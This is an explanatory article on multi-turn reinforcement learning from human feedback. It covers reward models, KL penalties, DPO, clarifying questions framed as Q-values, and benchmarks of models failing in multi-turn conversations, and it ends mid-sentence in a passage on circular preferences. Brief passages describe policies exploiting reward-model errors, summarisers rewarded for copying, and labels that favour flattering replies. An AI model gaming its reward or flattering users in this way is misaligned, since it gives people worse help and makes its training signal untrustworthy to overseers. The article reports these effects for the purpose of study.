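# Multi-turn reinforcement learning from human feedback: training language models on whole conversations

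## How models learn from human preferences between single replies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. It is used on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In outline, people compare two or more replies to the same message and pick the best. A separate model learns to predict their choices and scores each reply. Further training then shifts the language model towards replies with higher scores. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and RLHF is now one of several steps that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

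Standard, single-turn RLHF scores each reply separately and treats earlier messages only as fixed context. In a real conversation, a reply also affects what the user writes next. Multi-turn RLHF trains replies for their effect on the whole conversation. It keeps most of the single-turn mathematics but drops the assumption that a reply's consequences end with its own score.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert illustrates the effect of such training by giving two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has had only its initial training on web text, gives the right name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had RLHF and related training, answers in two sentences and stops.

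The example used from here on is less clear-cut. A tenant writes to a chatbot, "My heating has been broken for two weeks. Write a letter to my landlord." Reply A is a complete, polite letter with gaps for the names and dates. In reply B, the chatbot asks whether the tenant has already reported the fault in writing and whether they want a repair, a rent reduction or both. Many people would pick A because it does what the tenant asked, but some would pick B. The standard method uses such choices to train the model.

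### Policy, reward and trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behavior to get higher rewards. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, say 65°F, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and at first it is close to random. After each action the room warms or cools. This change of state is called the transition, and it depends partly on the heater and partly on physics that the thermostat does not control.

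The policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible reply $y$ in a given context $x$. The model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training changes these probabilities. A thermometer can supply the reward for a thermostat, but no instrument can measure how good a letter to a landlord is, so the reward has to come from people.

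### Turning comparisons into a score

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the pipeline that became the common template, which they used at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 only continued text. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers. In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to imitate human-written replies to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for the later stages, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

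Next, the labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine replies produces 36 pairs, and the labeller has to read the prompt only once. Ranks also avoid a problem with marks out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had found that people could not give consistent fine-grained absolute scores, while experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Comparisons are still noisy, and the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

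To get from choices to scores, the method assumes that each reply has a hidden number $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their numbers. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the finished letter has a score of 1.7 and the question a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.2, and $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$ is about 0.77, so the model predicts that 77 labellers in 100 would choose the letter. Scores of 11.7 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference affects it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the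 chance that one beats the other.

The hidden numbers have to come from somewhere, and this is the job of the reward model. Engineers take the fine-tuned language model, remove the layer that outputs next-token probabilities, and put in one that outputs a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

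where $y_w$ is the reply that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the comparisons. With the scores above, a labeller who chooses the letter adds 0.26 to the loss, and one who chooses the question adds 1.46. The second, surprising choice therefore pulls harder on the parameters. If labellers split 77 to 23, the pulls balance at a gap of 1.2, which is just the logarithm of the odds.

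The Bradley-Terry formula simplifies how people choose between replies. Because it gives each reply a single score, it cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also predicts that people will almost always choose the higher-scoring reply when the gap in scores is large, but people make mistakes at some constant rate. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

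Reward models are also only moderately accurate. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the held-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) gives a usual range of 60 to 75%. This accuracy is less poor than it seems, because the labellers agreed with each other at about the same rate. Still, the next stage treats the reward model's output as the quantity to maximise.

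### Maximising reward under a KL penalty

The last stage needs prompts but no new labels. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that reply. Without further constraints, this loop tends to go wrong. The standard reason, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximises only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Some possible replies score very highly even though no labeller would want them, and optimising for the score is an effective way to find them.

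The remedy is a cost for moving away from the reference policy. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the replies that the trained policy produces, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The constant $\beta$ scales the penalty. If training has made the letter to the landlord 20 times as probable as it was before, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the letter's score drops from 1.7 to 1.4. In practice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the policy usually receives the score once, at the end of the reply, but receives the penalty at each token.

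Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single answer and keeps its replies similar to the text the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a small model for continuing book excerpts in a positive tone, using an automatic classifier instead of human judges. The further they let the policy move from its starting point, the higher the reward rose and the less natural the text became.

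A KL penalty does not correct faults in the labels. In the same work, Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser on 60,000 comparisons and got what they called "smart copiers", models that copied whole sentences from the article but skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. Ziegler and colleagues thought one explanation was that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the reward model had correctly learned a bad preference. This problem is worse when people judge replies that flatter them.

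Most of the optimising uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, and makes replies that score higher than predicted more probable. The clipping rule in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) removes any incentive to change a probability by more than a set ratio in one update. Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. GRPO drops the extra network, samples a group of replies to the same prompt, and rates each reply by how far its score is above or below the group's average. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a formula that also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

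The pipeline had a large effect for its cost. Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers preferred the output of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, labellers chose InstructGPT's output 85% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so it is not a serious worry that the other judges came from the pool that had supplied that data.

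### Direct preference optimisation

The reinforcement learning stage is awkward to run because it uses several large models at once and has to generate new text throughout training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, comes from a short derivation.

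Take a single prompt $x$. The quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's replies, of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Now define a new policy, which takes the reference policy and multiplies up the replies with high reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

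The normalising term $Z(x)$, or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective for this prompt can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL term has its minimum, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy for this reward and $\beta$.

Knowing this does not help directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every reply the model could possibly write. The trick is to read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

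$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of two rewards. For the letter and the question,

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x).$$

The two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. They can do so because $Z$ depends on the prompt alone and both replies answer the same prompt, a condition that fails once two conversations have gone different ways. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can look up. Write $h(y)$ for $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a reply. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss, with the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$,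 yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\big].$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so $h$ is zero for both replies and the implied preference is 50%. Suppose a labeller chose the letter, and training doubles the letter's probability and halves the question's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference inside $\sigma$ rises to 0.14 and the implied preference for the letter rises to 53%. Each pair pushes the preferred reply's probability up and the rejected one's down, and the push is strongest for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

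DPO also has drawbacks. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, and Lambert notes that the probabilities of both often fall during training, the rejected one by more, which may make text that appeared in neither reply more likely. The basic version also learns from a fixed set of replies, which other models or earlier versions of the policy may have written. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, several later comparisons found DPO slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but the data usually matter more than the choice between the two. Developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler.

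Both are now parts of larger training recipes. Lambert describes one in which a model first imitates good answers, then learns from preferences, with reinforcement learning added for tasks that have checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Several developers in 2026 also train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. Developers use preferences mostly to train behaviour that has no checkable solution, including most of an assistant's behaviour in conversation.

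### From clips of behaviour to single replies

The comparison of single replies was not where the method began. Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and their human judges watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A clip shows a trajectory segment, a run of observations and actions in sequence. The predicted reward in their Bradley-Terry formula was accordingly a sum over all the steps in the clip:

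$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$. The policy then learned to maximise the sum of predicted rewards over time, so training could credit an action for later rewards it led to.

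Christiano and colleagues chose short clips as a compromise between whole trajectories, which earlier researchers had asked people to compare, and single frames. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier researchers in less than ten times as much human time, because each judgement took only three to five seconds. Comparing clips was nearly as fast as comparing single frames and significantly more helpful.

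Ziegler and colleagues had language models continue an excerpt with 24 tokens of text or write a summary, and labellers chose the best of four outputs. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with each summary under 48 tokens. They state in a footnote that the reward covers the entire summary and that the episode ends with it, which is correct for summaries because no further turn follows. Ouyang and colleagues then used the same arrangement for general instructions. Chat made up 8.4% of the prompts in their reward-model data, compared with 45.6% that asked for a piece of generated text, so a one-reply format still suited most of what they were training for.

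Comparing single replies also solved some practical problems. In the robot experiments, the two clips generally began from different situations. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparisons harder to interpret, since a judge may prefer a clip because the robot started in a better position. With text, a model can generate several replies to exactly the same prompt, so the labeller reads one context and a few short candidates. Training requires only a stored list of prompts, with no user present to respond. A real user, such as a tenant in the middle of a dispute with a landlord, is much harder to keep available, and cannot read the second reply without having already seen the first.

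### The contextual bandit

These choices changed the mathematical problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning the aim is to maximise a sum of rewards over $T$ steps,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma\, r(s_2, a_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\, r(s_T, a_T)\big], \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards and $p$ is the transition, the process that produces the next state from the current state and action. For the thermostat, $p$ is the physics of the room. For a chatbot, $p$ is mostly the user. Single-turn RLHF sets $T = 1$. The sum shrinks to one term, the discount has nothing to act on, and $p$ drops out of the problem altogether. Apart from the KL penalty, what is left is $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$.

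This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit, after the one-armed bandits of a casino. The player looks at some information (the context), pulls one lever and collects a payout, which ends the round. The player's choice does not affect the next context. Ouyang and colleagues call their training setup "a bandit environment" that presents a random prompt, takes a reply, returns a reward and ends the episode. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) formally describes the same setup as a decision process with a horizon of one.

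A model writes token by token, so even a single reply is a sequence of decisions, and PPO treats it that way. But within a reply, the next state is always the old text plus the new token, with no input from anyone else.

Comparisons between single replies can also use longer conversations. The context $x$ can hold ten earlier turns, and the model can learn to write a good eleventh. But it learns nothing from this about how its own earlier replies shaped those ten turns, because training treats them as part of a fixed prompt.

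The labeller can also think ahead and choose the question to the tenant in the belief that it will lead to a better letter. The score then includes a guess about the future, because the bandit episode ends before the tenant answers. Lang and colleagues argue that such guesses are very hard to make. In a similar case, where a chatbot lacks the information to answer well, asking for details may be the better action, but a rater cannot easily tell without seeing how the user responds and how the chatbot uses the response.

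## Treating a conversation as one decision problem

Multi-turn RLHF brings the tenant's answer back into training by treating the conversation as one long decision problem. The chatbot chooses several replies, the tenant responds to each, and the conversation receives a single score at the end.

### States, replies and the user's next message

Lang and colleagues write this down as a Markov decision process, the standard description of a problem with several decisions in a row. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Here the state is the transcript so far, and the action is a whole reply. Write $u_k$ for the user's message at turn $k$ and $y_k$ for the model's reply. Then

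$$s_k = (u_1, y_1, \dots, u_k), \qquad y_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k), \qquad u_{k+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_k, y_k).$$

The next state is the current transcript plus the reply and the user's next message. The transition $p$ is random because the user can respond to the same reply in different ways. The conversation ends after $T$ turns, and the full trajectory $\tau$ receives one conversation-level reward $R(\tau)$. When $T = 1$, the problem reduces to the contextual bandit.

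The objective keeps its earlier form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R(\tau)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_k)\big)\right].$$

The KL penalty extends easily to whole conversations. The probability of a conversation is a product of the user's probabilities and the model's. When two policies are compared on the same conversation, the user's factors are identical and cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the model's replies. Lang and colleagues prove that the divergence between two policies over whole conversations equals the expected sum of their divergences at each turn. Engineers therefore don't need a formula for $p$, only a person or program to play the user.

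A long transcript is a multi-turn problem only if the model's replies can change what comes next. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates static tests from interactive ones. MT-Bench, a popular set of 80 two-turn dialogues, is static because the second question is the same however the model answers the first. In an interactive test, the model can ask a clarifying question and learn a fact it would otherwise never have seen.

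The central quantity is the Q-value, the expected final reward if the model gives a certain reply now and then follows its policy to the end:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_k, y_k) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\big[R(\tau) \mid s_k, y_k\big].$$

Averaging the Q-values of all the replies the policy might give yields the value of the state, $V^{\pi}(s_k)$. At the last turn, the Q-value is just the reward for the finished transcript. At every earlier turn,

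$$Q^{\pi}(s_k, y_k) = \mathbb{E}_{u_{k+1} \sim p}\big[V^{\pi}(s_{k+1})\big],$$

so a reply is worth the average value of the situations it leads to. Lang and colleagues give the example of a seller who asks too high a price. The move may look bad at that turn but be good as part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

### A goal the model cannot see

The tenant knows whether they want a repair or a lower rent, but the chatbot has to infer it from the transcript. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the conversation as a partially observable process. The full state consists of the transcript and the user's goal $g$. The user's next message depends on both, but the model sees only the transcript. The reward, between 0 and 1, comes at the end. Because conversations are finite, the paper sets the discount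 to 1, so a late success counts as much as an early one.

A model in this position has, in effect, a belief $b_k(g)$ about what the user wants. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to update it after each message:

$$b_{k+1}(g) \;\propto\; b_k(g)\, P_U(u_{k+1} \mid s_k, y_k, g).$$

A question is informative if users with different goals would answer it differently. The answer to "Do you want a repair or a rent reduction?" changes the belief about the user's goal much more than the answer to "Anything else?"

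Averaging over the belief turns this back into the earlier problem, with $p(u \mid s,y) = \sum_g b(g)\, P_U(u \mid s,y,g)$, so the definition of the Q-value still holds. Because the goal is hidden, a reply can have a high Q-value without completing any part of the task. The hidden goal also makes the Q-value hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues point out that users with the same goal phrase their requests in very different ways, and with one reward per conversation, averaging out this variation takes many conversations.

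### When a clarifying question pays

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of training can differ. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the tenant wants a letter demanding a repair and a 0.4 probability that they want one demanding a rent reduction. The chatbot can write the repair letter immediately or first ask which letter the tenant wants. Raters who see only this turn score the letter 0.7 and the question 0.4.

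Now let the conversation run to its end. If the chatbot guessed right, the result is worth 1. If it guessed wrong, the tenant has to explain and wait for a second letter, and the result is worth 0.6. Asking first costs the tenant a little time and leads to the right letter, which makes it worth 0.9 under either reading. The Q-values are

$$Q(\text{answer}) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84, \qquad Q(\text{ask}) = 0.90.$$

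The raters preferred the letter, but the question leads to the better conversation.

A chatbot should sometimes answer without asking. If the likelier reading has probability $q$, answering is worth $q + 0.6(1-q)$, while asking is worth 0.9. Asking is therefore better only when $q$ is below 0.75, meaning that the chance of a wrong guess exceeds one in four. A tenant who adds "he refuses to fix it, so I want my rent cut" has made the request clear enough that the chatbot should write the letter straight away.

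The KL-penalised policy from the previous section multiplies the odds of one reply over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the first reply's score minus the second's. With $\beta = 0.1$, training on the raters' scores multiplies the odds of the letter over the question by about 20. Training on the Q-values instead multiplies the odds of the question over the letter by about 1.8, ignoring the penalty at later turns. Collecting more ratings would not help, because it would give a more precise estimate of the raters' scores, not of the Q-values.

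The Q-values in this example also depend on what the chatbot does later, because a Q-value is always defined for a reply and a policy together. Asking is worth 0.90 if the chatbot uses the answer well, but if careless follow-up cuts that to 0.80, answering at once becomes the better choice. If instead the chatbot is bad at giving up a wrong first draft, so that a corrected guess is worth only 0.3, the value of answering at once drops to 0.72, and asking is better until the probability of the likelier reading reaches about 0.86.

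### Are raters already looking ahead?

The example assumes that raters are short-sighted. Real raters may anticipate the tenant's answer, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) bases an argument on this possibility.

Knox and colleagues compare two accounts of what people judge when they compare two pieces of behaviour. The usual account is that people add up the rewards inside each piece. The alternative is that they judge each piece by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. Take a task where every step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two paths of two steps each have the same total, −2, even if one heads for the goal and the other leads away from it. If people add up rewards, they should have no preference. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer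 the path towards the goal, as the regret account predicts.

For a single reply, regret is the negative of the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,y) = Q^*(s,y) - V^*(s),$$

where the asterisk means that the best possible policy takes over afterwards. The best reply has an advantage of zero and every other reply a negative one. If the figures in the tenant example describe the best possible play, asking has an advantage of 0 and answering one of −0.06.

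This changes the meaning of a reward model trained on single replies. Researchers usually interpret its output as an immediate reward. Standard RLHF then maximises that reward one reply at a time, which in a conversation is equivalent to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero and ignoring all later rewards. Knox and colleagues call this "an unexplained decision". The comparisons cannot justify it either, because each side has only one reply. There is no later reward to discount, so the same scores fit any value of $\gamma$.

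On the regret account, the learned score estimates the optimal advantage, which already accounts for future rewards. The best score in every state is then zero, so no sequence of replies can total more than zero, and a policy reaches that total by choosing the top-scoring reply each time. This greedy choice is therefore optimal for any $\gamma$. The training procedure is the same on both accounts, so if the regret account is right, single-turn RLHF already solves the multi-turn problem.

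Adding up single-turn scores is a poor way to score a whole conversation. Adding 10 to every single-turn score changes none of the predicted choices, but it raises the total for a ten-turn conversation by 50 points more than the total for a five-turn one. In small simulated grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that this kind of arbitrary shift biased policies towards ending a task or towards never ending it.

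Their argument depends on whether raters can report long-run advantage. Knox and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that regret fitted a set of human preferences better than summed reward did, but their 2024 experiments used artificial preferences instead of human raters and did not involve language models. In dialogue, a rater would have to know how the best possible continuation goes, which Lang and colleagues think is very hard to tell from one turn. Even a rater who can tell may imagine a more competent chatbot than the one in training, and so overrate a question whose answer the chatbot will use poorly. Knox and colleagues accept that the regret model does not describe all human preferences and suggest looking for ways to bring people's judgements closer to it. Lang and colleagues tried something similar by asking raters to judge single turns by their effect on the whole conversation.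 The argument also assumes that the scores stay accurate on the conversation histories a model encounters in use, but covariate shift can make them inaccurate.

If raters accurately predicted how each reply would affect the rest of the conversation, and training followed their ratings, we would expect models to ask questions when the answers would help and to drop a guess once the user contradicts it.

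### The same task in one message and in several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models behave when a request arrives in pieces. It split each of about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards". One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting come in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, and must then correct this to five.

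GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing at each turn which shard fitted the conversation best. Nobody told the tested models that information would arrive gradually. As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the shards into one message as a bulleted list. They tested 15 models on six tasks, in which they wrote Python functions, database queries, table captions and document summaries, called software tools, and solved school mathematics problems. Ten runs per instruction and condition produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

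Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in shards, and the average drop was 39%. On database queries, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 86.5 with the bulleted list and 46.0 with the shards. Across all tasks, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance with the bulleted list, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Laban and colleagues also used the ten runs to measure aptitude, a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability, the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. On the same sharded instruction, a model's good and bad runs were about 50 points apart. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation happened to go.

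When Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions across more and more messages, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with just two. They had chosen complex instructions for this test, so the gap may well grow less for simpler requests.

Laban and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to early guessing. Models offered full solutions too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own earlier attempts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies added more assumptions. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Repeating every shard in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 on four tasks, still well below the 93.0 it scored with the full instruction. In the version published in 2026, Laban and colleagues add that warning the model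 in its system prompt improved scores by only about 1%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's earlier replies make its later ones worse. They replayed finished conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. Some of these improvements would come from trying several times, but on the one model for which they also replayed unedited conversations, editing helped more. Because the user's messages stayed fixed, the experiment measures only the harm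 a reply does when the model rereads it, and excludes any further effect on what the user says next.

Laban and colleagues compared ways of presenting a task, not ways of training a model, so their result is indirect evidence about training and cannot show that single-turn feedback caused the early guessing. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that it did, because training for helpfulness rewards a provisional answer and penalises evasion. Their explanation is plausible and matches how the raters behaved in the tenant example, but they did not test it by training models differently.

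The simulation is also a poor test of the benefit of asking questions. The simulated user reveals another shard whether or not the model asks for one, so a model that waits learns as much as one that asks. The simulation is a good test of the harm done by guessing and then sticking to the guess. Laban and colleagues call it a stress test and note that it covers only English text and tasks with checkable answers. They expect real conversations to go worse. Their scoring favors the sharded condition in one respect, because a model gets credit for the best of its several attempts.

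### How newer models do

Laban's team reran the original test in February 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop in accuracy shrank only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. When Liu and colleagues used four of the six tasks and revealed the shards in a more natural order, GPT-5.2 still fell from above 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 94.7% to 60.8%.

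Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) made the user less predictable in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. Over seven turns, the user reveals details, changes some of them and switches to a related task, but always ends on the original benchmark problem, so its answer key still applies. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the whole problem in one message and then over the seven turns.

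| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

All four models drop more on easy school mathematics than on software repair, which would be odd if task difficulty were the main cause. But the repair test has only 50 problems, so Gemini's two points are a single problem. Three other models scored zero on it over seven turns, and Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their allowed tool calls.

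Other tests from 2026 show smaller losses for some models. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Part of that gap may come from the automatic judge, which is not given the tool results from earlier requests. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models could look up documents. Most still did worse over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn accuracy. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) is closer to the tenant's case, because the model has to ask for the missing facts. Two Qwen3 reasoning models lost accuracy when they had to ask over several turns, while GPT-5-mini's accuracy held steady and Gemini-3-Flash's changed little. So the loss is common in 2026 but not universal, and its size depends a good deal on the test.

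Researchers disagree about whether training can remove failures in sharded conversations, where the user reveals the task in pieces. Liu and colleagues argue that neither larger models nor better training will be enough, because users leave out information that no model can recover. This is true of a model that must answer the first message without asking questions, but it does not explain failure at the end of a sharded conversation, when the user has supplied everything. Their own remedy, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6% without adding any facts about the task.

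Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, closed most of the gap by training, at least for five small open models on school mathematics. They first taught each model to hold off answering or ask a question while details were missing. They then trained its final answer, after a conversation containing its own replies, to match the answer it gives when all the details come in a single message. The models reached 92 to 100% of their original single-message accuracy, so they already had the ability to solve the problems, and their behaviour in conversation had caused the gap. After the first stage alone, the models held off too often, like a chatbot that keeps asking after the probability of the likelier reading has passed 0.75.

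## Learning from comparisons of whole conversations

Chen and colleagues could train models on school mathematics because each problem has a known answer, but someone has to judge a finished conversation about broken heating. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) have the judge choose the better of two complete conversations that begin from the same starting point. Because the conversations are complete, the judge can see how the tenant answered the clarifying question and what letter resulted.

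Lang and colleagues also drop the Bradley-Terry assumption that every conversation has a score. They look for a policy whose conversations are preferred at least half the time when compared with those of any other policy. This differs from seeking a high score when preferences are circular, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose the chatbot can help the tenant in three styles. A brisk conversation produces the letter at once. A careful one starts with questions about dates and earlier complaints, and an explanatory one sets out the tenant's rights along the way. Three raters rank the styles as follows:

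| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | brisk | careful | explanatory |
| Ben | careful | explanatory | brisk |
| Carla | explanatory | brisk | careful |

Anna and Carla prefer brisk to careful, Anna and Ben prefer careful to explanatory, and Ben and Carla prefer explanatory to brisk. A rater picked at random therefore prefers the first style in each of these pairs with probability 2/3. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single person's preferences can also form a cycle, if they judge options on three features and pick whichever is better on two of them.

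No set of scores can reproduce this circle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 2/3 means a score difference of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the scores would have to satisfy

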